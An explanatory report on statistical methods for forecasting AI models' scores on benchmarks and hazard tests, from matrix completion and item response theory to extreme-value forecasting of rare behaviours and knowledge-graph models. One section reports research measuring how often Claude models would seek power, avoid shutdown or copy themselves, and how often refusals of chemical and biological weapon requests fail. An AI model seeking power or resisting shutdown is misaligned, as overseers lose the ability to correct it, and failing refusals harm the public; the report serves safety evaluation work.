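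Regression on correlated benchmarks is closest to the example with A, B and C. For each target benchmark, the version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested finds up to seven other benchmarks that predict it well, fits a separate line for each, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to lines with a higher R² (the share of the target's variance that the line explains). For example, if one line has an R² of 0.9 and predicts 40, and another has 0.6 and predicts 50, the combined prediction is (0.9 × 40 + 0.6 × 50) / 1.5 = 44. The method only uses a pair of benchmarks if at least five models have taken both. If a model hasn't taken any of the chosen benchmarks, its cell stays blank. A second version does the same with similar models instead of similar benchmarks.

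Two benchmarks can appear to predict each other well by chance when few models have taken both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for each benchmark's most correlated partner and found a median correlation of 0.97, but many benchmarks share only a few models. A benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web searching correlated at 0.99 based on just five models, all among the most capable. Even if two tests were unrelated, five models would give a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 4% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. A search through 100 unrelated tests would therefore find about four that looked like excellent predictors. This mistake would be especially likely for hazard tests with only a handful of public results.

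Nearest-neighbour methods are simpler still. One version finds the models whose scores are closest to the target model's on the tests they share, and averages their scores on the missing test. This average can't be higher than the best score recorded on that test, so the method can never predict that a new model will set a record, which is a serious weakness for predicting threshold crossings. Another version averages the target model's own standardised scores on the benchmarks most correlated with the missing one. It can predict a record, because a model far above average on those benchmarks gets a prediction far above average on the missing one.

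### Which method predicts best?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared twelve prediction methods, each with seven ways of transforming the scores. They hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the remaining data, and repeated this with different random splits. The results below use the logit transformation. The percentage error is the gap between the predicted and true scores, divided by the true score.

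| Method | Median percentage error | Hidden cells predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.75% | 72% |
| BenchPress | 7.77% | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute | 8.49% | 100% |
| Nearest models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Nuclear norm minimisation | 10.97% | 100% |
| Nearest benchmarks | 11.15% | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 13.07% | 100% |
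| Benchmark average | 15.56% | 100% |

BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63, meaning that half of its predictions were within 4.63 points of the actual score. Both regressions had an error of 4.69, Soft-Impute had 5.10, and the benchmark average had 10.04. The regressions look about as accurate as BenchPress, but their errors cover only the cells they filled. The cells the regressions left blank have the least related data, so they are probably the hardest to predict. For dangerous capabilities, they are also likely to matter most.

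The comparison is less reliable for ranking the weaker methods. Nuclear norm minimisation and nearest benchmarks both did best at the largest setting that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried, so a wider search might have improved their results. For probabilistic matrix factorisation, Zeng and Papailiopoulos adjusted only the number of factors and used a single best estimate instead of the many samples that Zhao and colleagues used.

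The logit transformation reduced the median percentage error of BenchPress's method only slightly, from 8.25% with raw scores to 7.77%. In the example with A, B and C, using it instead of raw scores changed the prediction by 11 points. Most hidden benchmark scores lie within the range of the known ones, where a straight line and a curve give similar predictions. The difference is larger for a model stronger than any with a known result, and a median over ordinary cells reflects little of the error in that case.

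Zeng and Papailiopoulos also varied how much data a model or benchmark needed to stay in the matrix. When they kept nearly everything, only 7.6% of the cells had scores and the median error was 4.92 points. When they kept only the 53 models and 53 benchmarks with the most data, 47.6% of the cells had scores and the median error fell to 3.83 points. The improvement is modest, and it is unclear how much comes from having more data and how much from dropping unusual models and tests.

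They then ran BenchPress on other collections of scores. On an August 2026 update of their own matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points. It was 2.87 on results from HELM, the Stanford collection, and 2.89 on Every Eval Ever, a community collection of evaluation results. These errors are smaller partly because some scores are easier to predict. Guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of 4.12 on HELM and 7.00 on Every Eval Ever. BenchPress cut that error by about 30% on HELM and 59% on Every Eval Ever.

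A language model can also predict the missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models, and asked it to fill in the gap. With the real names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.50 points, lower than BenchPress's. With the names removed, its median error was 4.70 points, almost the same as BenchPress's. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had seen public leaderboards in training, or because it could use general knowledge about the models and tests. Only the general knowledge would help with an unpublished hazard test.

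Observational scaling laws, an older method that other researchers proposed in 2024, summarise each model using a fixed set of standard benchmarks and then fit a separate curve for each target test. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, this method had a median error of 5.94 points at best, partly because it needs a set of benchmarks that nearly every model has taken. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that it is better suited than their own method to predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models, when the matrix contains no model of similar strength. Evaluators face this situation when a new model is more capable than every model they have tested.

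### Choosing which benchmarks to run

The choice of tests matters when an evaluator runs only a few on a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these probe benchmarks one at a time. They tried each of the 133 benchmarks alone and kept the one that gave the lowest overall error, then repeatedly added whichever remaining benchmark lowered the error most. They made a second set using only 25 cheap benchmarks.

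| Probe set | Benchmarks | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces Rating, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
| Cheap only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |

GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the two benchmarks in both sets, are collections of hard exam-style questions. The others mostly test reasoning, mathematics and coding. Limiting the probes to cheap benchmarks makes the predictions slightly less accurate, because many of the most informative benchmarks are inexpensive to run.

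Choosing one probe at a time can miss a good combination, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks. The best set had an error of 4.47 points, only slightly lower than the 4.55 from choosing one at a time. The full list has about 321 million possible sets of five, too many to check, so they searched only among 30 promising benchmarks, which returned the same five probes.

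Errors for a new model would probably be larger than these, for two reasons. First, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes on the same matrix they used to measure the error, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from quirks of those scores. They acknowledge this and recommend choosing new probes whenever the matrix changes.

The second reason is that the reported median includes the probe scores as predictions with zero error. Up to 420 of the 2,604 scores (16%) could be probe scores. If all 420 are, the reported median is only about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. The true median for those scores is therefore higher than 3.93, although the published figure doesn't show by how much.

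The probes also minimise the error over the whole matrix, which contains few hazard tests. To estimate one cyber test, an evaluator would do better to choose probes that predict scores on that test. These might include cheaper hacking exercises instead of science questions. Choosing them requires results on the cyber test from enough earlier models to show which cheap tests predict it.

### A neural network trained to fill in matrices

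The methods above fit a new set of numbers to each matrix. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) instead trained one neural network, MatrixFormer, to complete any matrix. It has about 78 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

The network learned entirely from artificial data. A program generated more than a million matrices, many of them built from a few latent factors, and hid between 5% and 75% of the cells in most of them. In some matrices, the chance that a cell was missing depended on its value, as it might if developers published only good results. During training, the network adjusted its parameters to predict the hidden values. The parameters then stay fixed, and the network predicts every missing value in a new matrix in one pass.

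The network stores a list of numbers for each cell of the matrix. In each of eight rounds, it updates every cell's list using the other cells in the same row, then those in the same column. It can therefore estimate a missing cyber score from the model's other results and from other models' cyber results. Saha and colleagues didn't train the network to calculate latent factors, but they found that its internal numbers contained them. A linear formula applied to those numbers recovered 99% of the variance in the true factors on the simplest artificial matrices they tested and 86% on the most complex.

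MatrixFormer was tested on four matrices of benchmark scores. For each model in turn, it was given the scores on up to 15 tests and predicted the others. It was compared with kernel ridge regression, which predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones using the correlations between tests. The errors below are in standard deviations of each test's scores, so an error of 0.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 16 points means a typical miss of about 8 points.

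| Matrix | Models × tests | Cells with scores | MatrixFormer error | Kernel ridge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged (nine collections) | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress data | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer did better than kernel ridge on the two matrices with many gaps, which are more like the public record of frontier models. The two methods were about equal on MTEB, and MatrixFormer was slightly worse on MMLU, where there is plenty of data to estimate the correlations directly. On the early BenchPress data, kernel ridge did only about as well as predicting each test's average, so it was a weak baseline for MatrixFormer to beat. An error of 0.907 standard deviations is still large.

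Saha and colleagues didn't compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress method on these scores, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. Their errors also can't be compared with the 4.63 points above, because that figure is a median and theirs are averages of squared errors, which large misses affect much more. The nearest comparison is on film ratings, where they tested MatrixFormer against a factorisation method with offsets like BenchPress's. MatrixFormer was slightly better on one set of ratings and slightly worse on the other.

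Predictions can be unreliable when a test has very few scores. In one of the ten parts of the merged matrix, a test had only two known scores for estimating its average and spread, and another model's score was 15 standard deviations above that average. Kernel ridge's error on that part rose to 1.41, while MatrixFormer's was 0.72. A hazard test with two published results could cause the same problem, particularly if both are close to zero.

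For each missing cell, BenchPress's basic method gives one number, such as 53 or 64 for model C. MatrixFormer gives a probability for each of 5,000 ranges of values, and Saha and colleagues use the average of this distribution as the prediction. An evaluator could add up the probabilities for ranges above 60 to estimate the chance that C crosses the threshold, which would be more useful than either single number. Saha and colleagues haven't yet checked whether these probabilities are accurate.

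## What can be predicted when a test or behaviour has no results at all?

Matrix methods learn about a test from models' scores on it, so they can't learn anything about a test that no model has taken. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress method fits a test with no scores, only the penalty on large factor values remains. That penalty is smallest when both values are zero, so the method predicts just the model's average standardised score.

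BenchPress couldn't turn that average into points, because the conversion uses the mean and standard deviation of the column's own scores. For a model one standard deviation above average, the predicted score would be 73 if the new test had a mean logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but 8 if the test were much harder, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. We can't tell from the matrix which prediction is more likely to be right.

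To make a prediction, a method needs information from outside the matrix. This can come from the questions themselves, a few runs on older models, or a language model's general knowledge. For a behaviour that a model has never shown, it can come from how close the model came to showing it. Most of the evidence again concerns ordinary benchmarks, although the researchers who forecast rare behaviours tested their method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances.

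### Estimating how hard a question is

Item response theory works one question at a time. Epoch AI's index applies its formula to whole benchmarks, but the original describes a single question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers correctly. The model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b and its discrimination a correspond to the capability, difficulty and slope in Epoch AI's formula. This is called the two-parameter version because each question has two numbers, a and b.

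On a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 0 has an 18% chance of answering correctly, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the chances would be 43%, 50% and 57%, so the answer would be weak evidence about which model is stronger.

Analysts estimate a and b from the answers of many models. A new model then needs to answer only some of the questions. Suppose it tries four, all with a discrimination of 1 and with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and gets the two easiest right. Its most likely ability is 0.5, because at that value the formula gives an expected score of two out of four. For a fifth question it hasn't tried, with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 1.5, its predicted chance of answering correctly is 27%.

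This works only if other models have already answered the fifth question, because their answers are the evidence for its difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, and name one exception, the linear logistic test model. It calculates a question's difficulty from the question's features:

b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

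Each q describes a feature, such as the number of reasoning steps, each w is that feature's weight, and c is a constant. Analysts learn the weights from questions that models have answered and then apply them to questions that no model has tried. Suppose c is −2, each reasoning step adds 0.5, and needing specialist knowledge adds 1. A new question that has four steps and needs specialist knowledge has a difficulty of −2 + 2 + 1 = 1.

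Averaging the model's chances of answering each question correctly gives a predicted score for a test that nobody has run. If the new test has equal numbers of questions with estimated difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the model with an ability of 0.5 should score about 21%.

The prediction depends heavily on the list of features. Two questions with the same features get the same predicted difficulty, even if one contains a trap. A feature that never occurs in the answered questions has no estimated weight, which is a bigger problem when predicting hazards. If no earlier question required hands-on laboratory skill, there is no data for estimating how much harder that requirement makes a laboratory test.

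The estimates of a and b may also be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data these methods were designed for. A national exam might have thousands of candidates and fifty questions, whereas AI data usually has far more questions than test-takers.

### Which abilities do the questions measure?

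A prediction for a new test also has to start from the right ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is a method for finding which abilities existing questions depend on. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. For two abilities, the usual formula of this type replaces a(θ − b) with a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where d reflects the question's difficulty. A question with a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero measures almost only the first ability.

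Six of the benchmarks covered general reasoning and ten came from Ai2's own suite of safety tests. Ai2 left these labels out of the data, but the analysis still produced two main abilities, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. This is not very surprising, because Ai2 chose the benchmarks from those two groups. A collection with other kinds of test might produce different abilities.

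The results for particular benchmarks are more informative:

- BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. A low score may partly mean that the model misunderstood the question.
- WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it also depended more on reasoning. In Ai2's data a model scores well by refusing or failing to supply the knowledge, so the models with stronger reasoning scored lower.
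- HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions measured safety, but its questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less closely related to it.

An analyst who classifies a new test of dangerous knowledge as a safety test and predicts its scores from jailbreak tests could be badly wrong. General reasoning scores would be a better starting point. The analyst would also need to check whether a higher score means more or less dangerous knowledge, because some evaluators report WMDP as the share of dangerous questions a model answers correctly.

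Names for recovered abilities are tentative. An audit of HarmBench, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), found that a single ability could not explain the results, but it could not establish what the additional ones represent. Analysts have also used item response theory to shorten safety tests, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports recovering scores and rankings from a small fraction of the questions. Both uses need answers to a question before they can place it, so neither is enough to predict results on a test that nobody has run. The analyst still has to decide which older questions the new ones resemble.

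### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) make that decision by rating each question on a fixed set of 18 scales they wrote. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

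Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean the same on every scale, so they used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10 should be able to answer a level-2 question, and about one in 1,000 a level-4 question. They haven't yet calibrated this properly. A question can have very different ratings on different scales. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

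GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand, discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

To build a model's profile, Zhou and colleagues run it on the questions and look at one scale at a time. For each level, they keep only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale, so that a failure is more likely to come from the demand they want to measure. They then fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on knowledge of natural science, about 3,800 questions qualified. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3.

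This ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. If an evaluator repeated the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the average score would drop from 62% to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. It also doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator tested, whereas abilities from factor analysis or ordinary item response theory can shift when somebody adds new models to the data.

Comparing a model's profile with a test's ratings gives a rough forecast before anyone runs the test. For example, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model scores 90.5%. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, requires about 4 or 5 on some of these scales, and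 the model scores 13.3%.

The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but by Zhou and colleagues' criteria it mainly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's record. Each of the 20 benchmarks missed something its designers claimed to measure, measured something they hadn't claimed, or both.

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate the chance that the model answers a given question correctly. Each forest's only inputs are the 19 numbers for the question. They compared the forests with two predictors that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned for this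 task.

The table's ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher predicted probability than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. Both are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight given to the stronger ones.

| Predictor | Ranking score, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Ranking score, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
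|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 |

On new tasks, the demand ratings are only slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama at ranking questions, but their calibration error is less than a third as large. Calibration matters more than ranking when a test has no results, because the predicted score for the whole test is the average of the predicted probabilities. Training a predictor on the ratings for one model also took only 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

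Entirely new benchmarks were harder to predict. The ranking score for the demand ratings fell to 0.75 and the calibration error rose to 0.04, though Zhou and colleagues report that the other two predictors worsened far more. The predicted score for a single benchmark could still be off by more than 4 points, since an overestimate on one benchmark may cancel an underestimate on another when the calibration error is calculated.

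The drop was mostly in models that reason at length before answering. Their ranking scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues mostly attribute this to gaps in their data, since 20 benchmarks can't cover every combination of demands and contain few questions that defeat the best models. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Current frontier models are much stronger and also reason at length, so predictions based on these questions would probably be less accurate for them.

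With this approach, an evaluator could rate the questions in a secret hazard test and share only the ratings, and outsiders could then estimate the score of any model with a profile. However, the scales were made for text questions with a single checkable answer. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones, which would rule out most laboratory protocols and hacking exercises.

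The knowledge scales are also very broad. A single scale covers physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy and earth science, so a model trained without virology papers could still have a high ability on it, and the prediction for a virology test would be too high.

### Running the test on weaker models first

An evaluator who has the new test can run it on a few older models before trying it on the strongest one. They can then use observational scaling laws (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) to relate the older models' scores to their general capability and extrapolate to stronger models.

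Suppose three older models have general capabilities of −1, 0 and 1, and score 2%, 5% and 12% on a new hacking test. The logits of these scores (−3.89, −2.94 and −1.99) lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 0.95 per unit of capability. For a new model with a capability of 3, the line gives a logit of −0.09, or a score of 48%.

The forecast is fragile because the new model is so far from the old ones. If the weakest model had scored 4% instead of 2%, a difference of one task on a 50-task test, the best-fitting line would be flatter and the forecast would be 28%. Running more older models would help, and many are cheap to run. Evaluators can also run open models without the developer's permission.

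This method doesn't work on an empty column, and the scores in the column have to be above zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's zeros on the Zero Energy cyber range, for example, would have given the curve no trend to follow. Partial credit could help, because weaker models get different scores if the evaluator records how many steps of an attack each one completes, even when none of them finishes.

The forecast also assumes that the new model follows the same curve as the old ones, and heavy training on software security could break that pattern.

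### Asking a language model to guess

A language model can supply outside knowledge about what a test involves and how strong each model is. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores, including real names in the prompt cut its median error from 4.70 points to 3.50. But each prompt also included five similar models' scores on the target benchmark, which were direct evidence of how hard it was, so the experiment did not test prediction for a benchmark with no results.

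Memory of published leaderboards could account for all of this improvement. If GPT-5.5 remembered about one in six of the hidden scores exactly and predicted the others as well as it did without names, its median error would fall from 4.70 to 3.50. This assumes that its errors without names follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones.

GPT-5.5 can't have remembered every score, because the matrix includes its own results, which OpenAI published only after training it. General knowledge may also have helped, for example if GPT-5.5 recognised that a model was the small version of a stronger one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested GPT-5.5 only with all the names or with none, so their results don't separate memory from general knowledge. A cleaner experiment would use only models and benchmarks that appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

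For an unpublished hazard test, 4.70 is the more realistic figure, and even that requires five other models' scores on the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also mention a 2025 method by Park and colleagues in which language models predict scores from text descriptions alone. This method can be applied to a test with no results, but a description of a hazard test may leave out the details that make the test hard.

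### Forecasting a behaviour that hasn't happened yet

Sometimes the missing result is a behaviour that didn't occur in a small test but could occur once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this by extrapolating from a small number of queries to a much larger number of queries to the same model. The method uses no results from other models or tests.

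The method relies on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to the query shows the behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 for that request. A tester who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal, but measuring the probability shows how close the model is to complying and how this varies with the wording.

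Jones and colleagues look at the queries with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line in the highest part of the range. The score that only one query in n exceeds, written ψ(n), then satisfies:

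ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here a is the slope, which is negative, and b is a constant. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten highest scores in the sample. Rearranging gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints the first of these with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest probability is 0.01%, so an estimated one query in 100 exceeds that level. The highest is 0.1%. A line through these two points has a slope of about −8.0 and a constant of about −22.4, and gives the following forecasts.

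| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A harmful answer can be likely across many queries even if it is unlikely on any single one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

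Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, mostly for older Claude models, and compared them with results on up to 90,000 other queries. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, they simulated up to 500,000 queries. Their baseline assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

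The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Average error | Average error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a high probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method did better with larger samples. With 900 queries used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

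The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The forecast of the worst query's probability was off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. It correctly predicted when that probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

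They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions that set up its role. The average error for the worst case was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would need a forecast when no instructions in the sample made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

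To use the method, a tester must be able to send the model many queries and either read the probabilities it assigns to words or sample many answers to each query. A published score is not enough. The tester must also define the behaviour in advance and have an automatic way to recognise it, so the method can't discover a danger that nobody has thought of. If every sampled answer is a refusal, all the estimated probabilities are zero and there is no line to fit.

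The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase.

For chemical and biological misuse, the result is mainly a forecast of how often a model's refusals will fail, so it is evidence more about the model's propensity than about its knowledge.

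## Do graph models that use other kinds of relation predict better?

A graph model can use scores together with facts that a score matrix leaves out, such as that one model is a fine-tuned version of another, or that two tests both require a model to find errors in laboratory protocols. The published comparisons suggest that such information improves predictions a little when a model has few scores and hardly at all when it has many. These comparisons all use ordinary benchmarks, and none tests a full graph of models, developers, skills and hazards.

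### Turning evaluation records into a graph

Such a graph has several kinds of node: models, developers, base models (which other models build on), tests, skills and hazards. Each link has a type, and some links have details attached. These are invented examples for Elm and the other models in the earlier table:

| From | Link type | To | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | scored on | Coding | 85%, with date and test settings |
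| Elm | built on | Dogwood | – |
| Elm | developed by | Company X | – |
| Cyber range | requires | Multi-step planning | An analyst's judgement |
| Cyber range | gives evidence about | Cyber attack | An analyst's judgement |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and a public repository that could supply many of the score links. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record identifies the model and its developer, and has fields for who ran the test, when, with what settings, and whether a higher score is better. The last field matters for hazards because a score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxic answers but poor if it measures programming problems solved.

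Scores also depend on the test settings. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another. The repository keeps both results, and users decide which records to treat as duplicates.

Most records lack these details. On average across the repository's 31 formats, 27% of records name the service that ran the model, 23% give the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), and 3% give the model's number of parameters. A graph built from this repository would have many score links but little reliable information about test conditions. The format also has no section for skills or hazards, so analysts would have to add those links from elsewhere, such as the risk areas in Gray Swan's tracker.

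### Scoring a link by hand

You can think of a graph as a stack of tables, one for each type of link. A stack of tables is called a tensor, and tensor factorisation describes every node and every link type with a few numbers, much as matrix factorisation does for models and tests. DistMult is one of the simplest versions:

score = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + h₃r₃t₃ + …

The h values describe the node where the link starts, the t values describe the node where it ends, and the r values describe the type of link. The logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

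Suppose a fitted method gives Elm the numbers (2, 1, 0.5) and the hacking puzzles (0.8, 0.6, −0.4). The link type "solves most of" has the numbers (1, 0.5, 1). The score is:

(2 × 1 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 1 × −0.4) = 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.7

This gives an 85% chance that Elm solves most of the puzzles. If the link type "refuses most of" has the numbers (0.2, −1, 1), the same numbers for Elm and the puzzles give a score of 0.32 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.48, or a 38% chance that Elm refuses most of them. A method with separate link types can therefore predict capability and propensity separately, while using both kinds of result to work out Elm's numbers.

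To predict a percentage instead of a yes or no, an analyst can skip the logistic step and fit the sum to the logits of the known scores. If the graph contains only one type of link, the r values just rescale each factor and DistMult becomes ordinary matrix factorisation, so any improvement over matrix factorisation has to come from the other types of link.

DistMult has two weaknesses here. One is that it gives the same score in both directions, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. It can't distinguish "Elm is built on Dogwood" from "Dogwood is built on Elm". ComplEx, a related method, fixes this by using complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part:

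score = real part of (h₁r₁t̄₁ + h₂r₂t̄₂ + …)

The bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. For example, if one factor has Elm = 1, Dogwood = i and "built on" = i, where i² = −1, the score for Elm built on Dogwood is 1 × i × (−i) = 1, and the score for Dogwood built on Elm is i × i × 1 = −1. Score links don't need this distinction between directions, since they always run from a model to a test.

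The other weakness is in how these methods are usually trained. They need examples of false links, and they often get them by pairing nodes at random and assuming that any unrecorded link is false. In evaluation data, an unrecorded link usually means that nobody ran the test or published the result. A method trained this way would learn that untested models lack the capability, which is a dangerous mistake. Analysts should train only on recorded passes and failures.

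### Updating a node from its neighbours

A relational graph convolution is a neural network that calculates each node's numbers partly from the nodes linked to it. In each round, it updates every node i with this formula:

h′(i) = σ( W₀h(i) + Σ_r (1/c_r) Σ_j W_r h(j) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- h(i) is the node's current list of numbers, and h′(i) is the updated list.
- The inner sum covers every neighbour j that has a link of type r to node i, and c_r is the number of those neighbours.
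- W_r is a table of weights for links of type r, and W₀ is the table for the node's own numbers.
- σ is a simple function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero.

Suppose one number represents each model's general skill, and Elm starts at 0 because it has no results. Elm is built on Dogwood, which has a skill of 1.5, and the network has learned a weight of 0.8 for "built on". Elm also has the same developer as Alder and Cedar, which have skills of −1.0 and 0.5. Their average is −0.25, and the learned weight for "same developer" is 0.2. Elm's new value is (0.8 × 1.5) + (0.2 × −0.25) = 1.15. Most of this estimate comes from Dogwood, because base models were better guides in training than other models from the same developer.

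A second round adds information from neighbours of neighbours, so a new test could get information from older tests through a shared skill. After the last round, a formula like DistMult scores the missing links from the updated numbers.

A graph model that uses a separate table for each link type needs many weights. If each node has 100 numbers, each table has 10,000 weights. Some versions reduce the total by building all the tables from a few shared ones, but a rare link type still has little training data.

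### What direct comparisons found

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to fill gaps in their results for models that work with images and text: probabilistic matrix factorisation, deep matrix factorisation (a neural-network version) and graph-convolutional matrix completion. They hid 20% of the scores and measured each method's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The figures below are for accuracy scores, in points.

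| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 7.4 |
| Deep matrix factorisation | 8.6 |
| Graph-convolutional completion | 18.7 |
| Predicting an average score | 19.0 |

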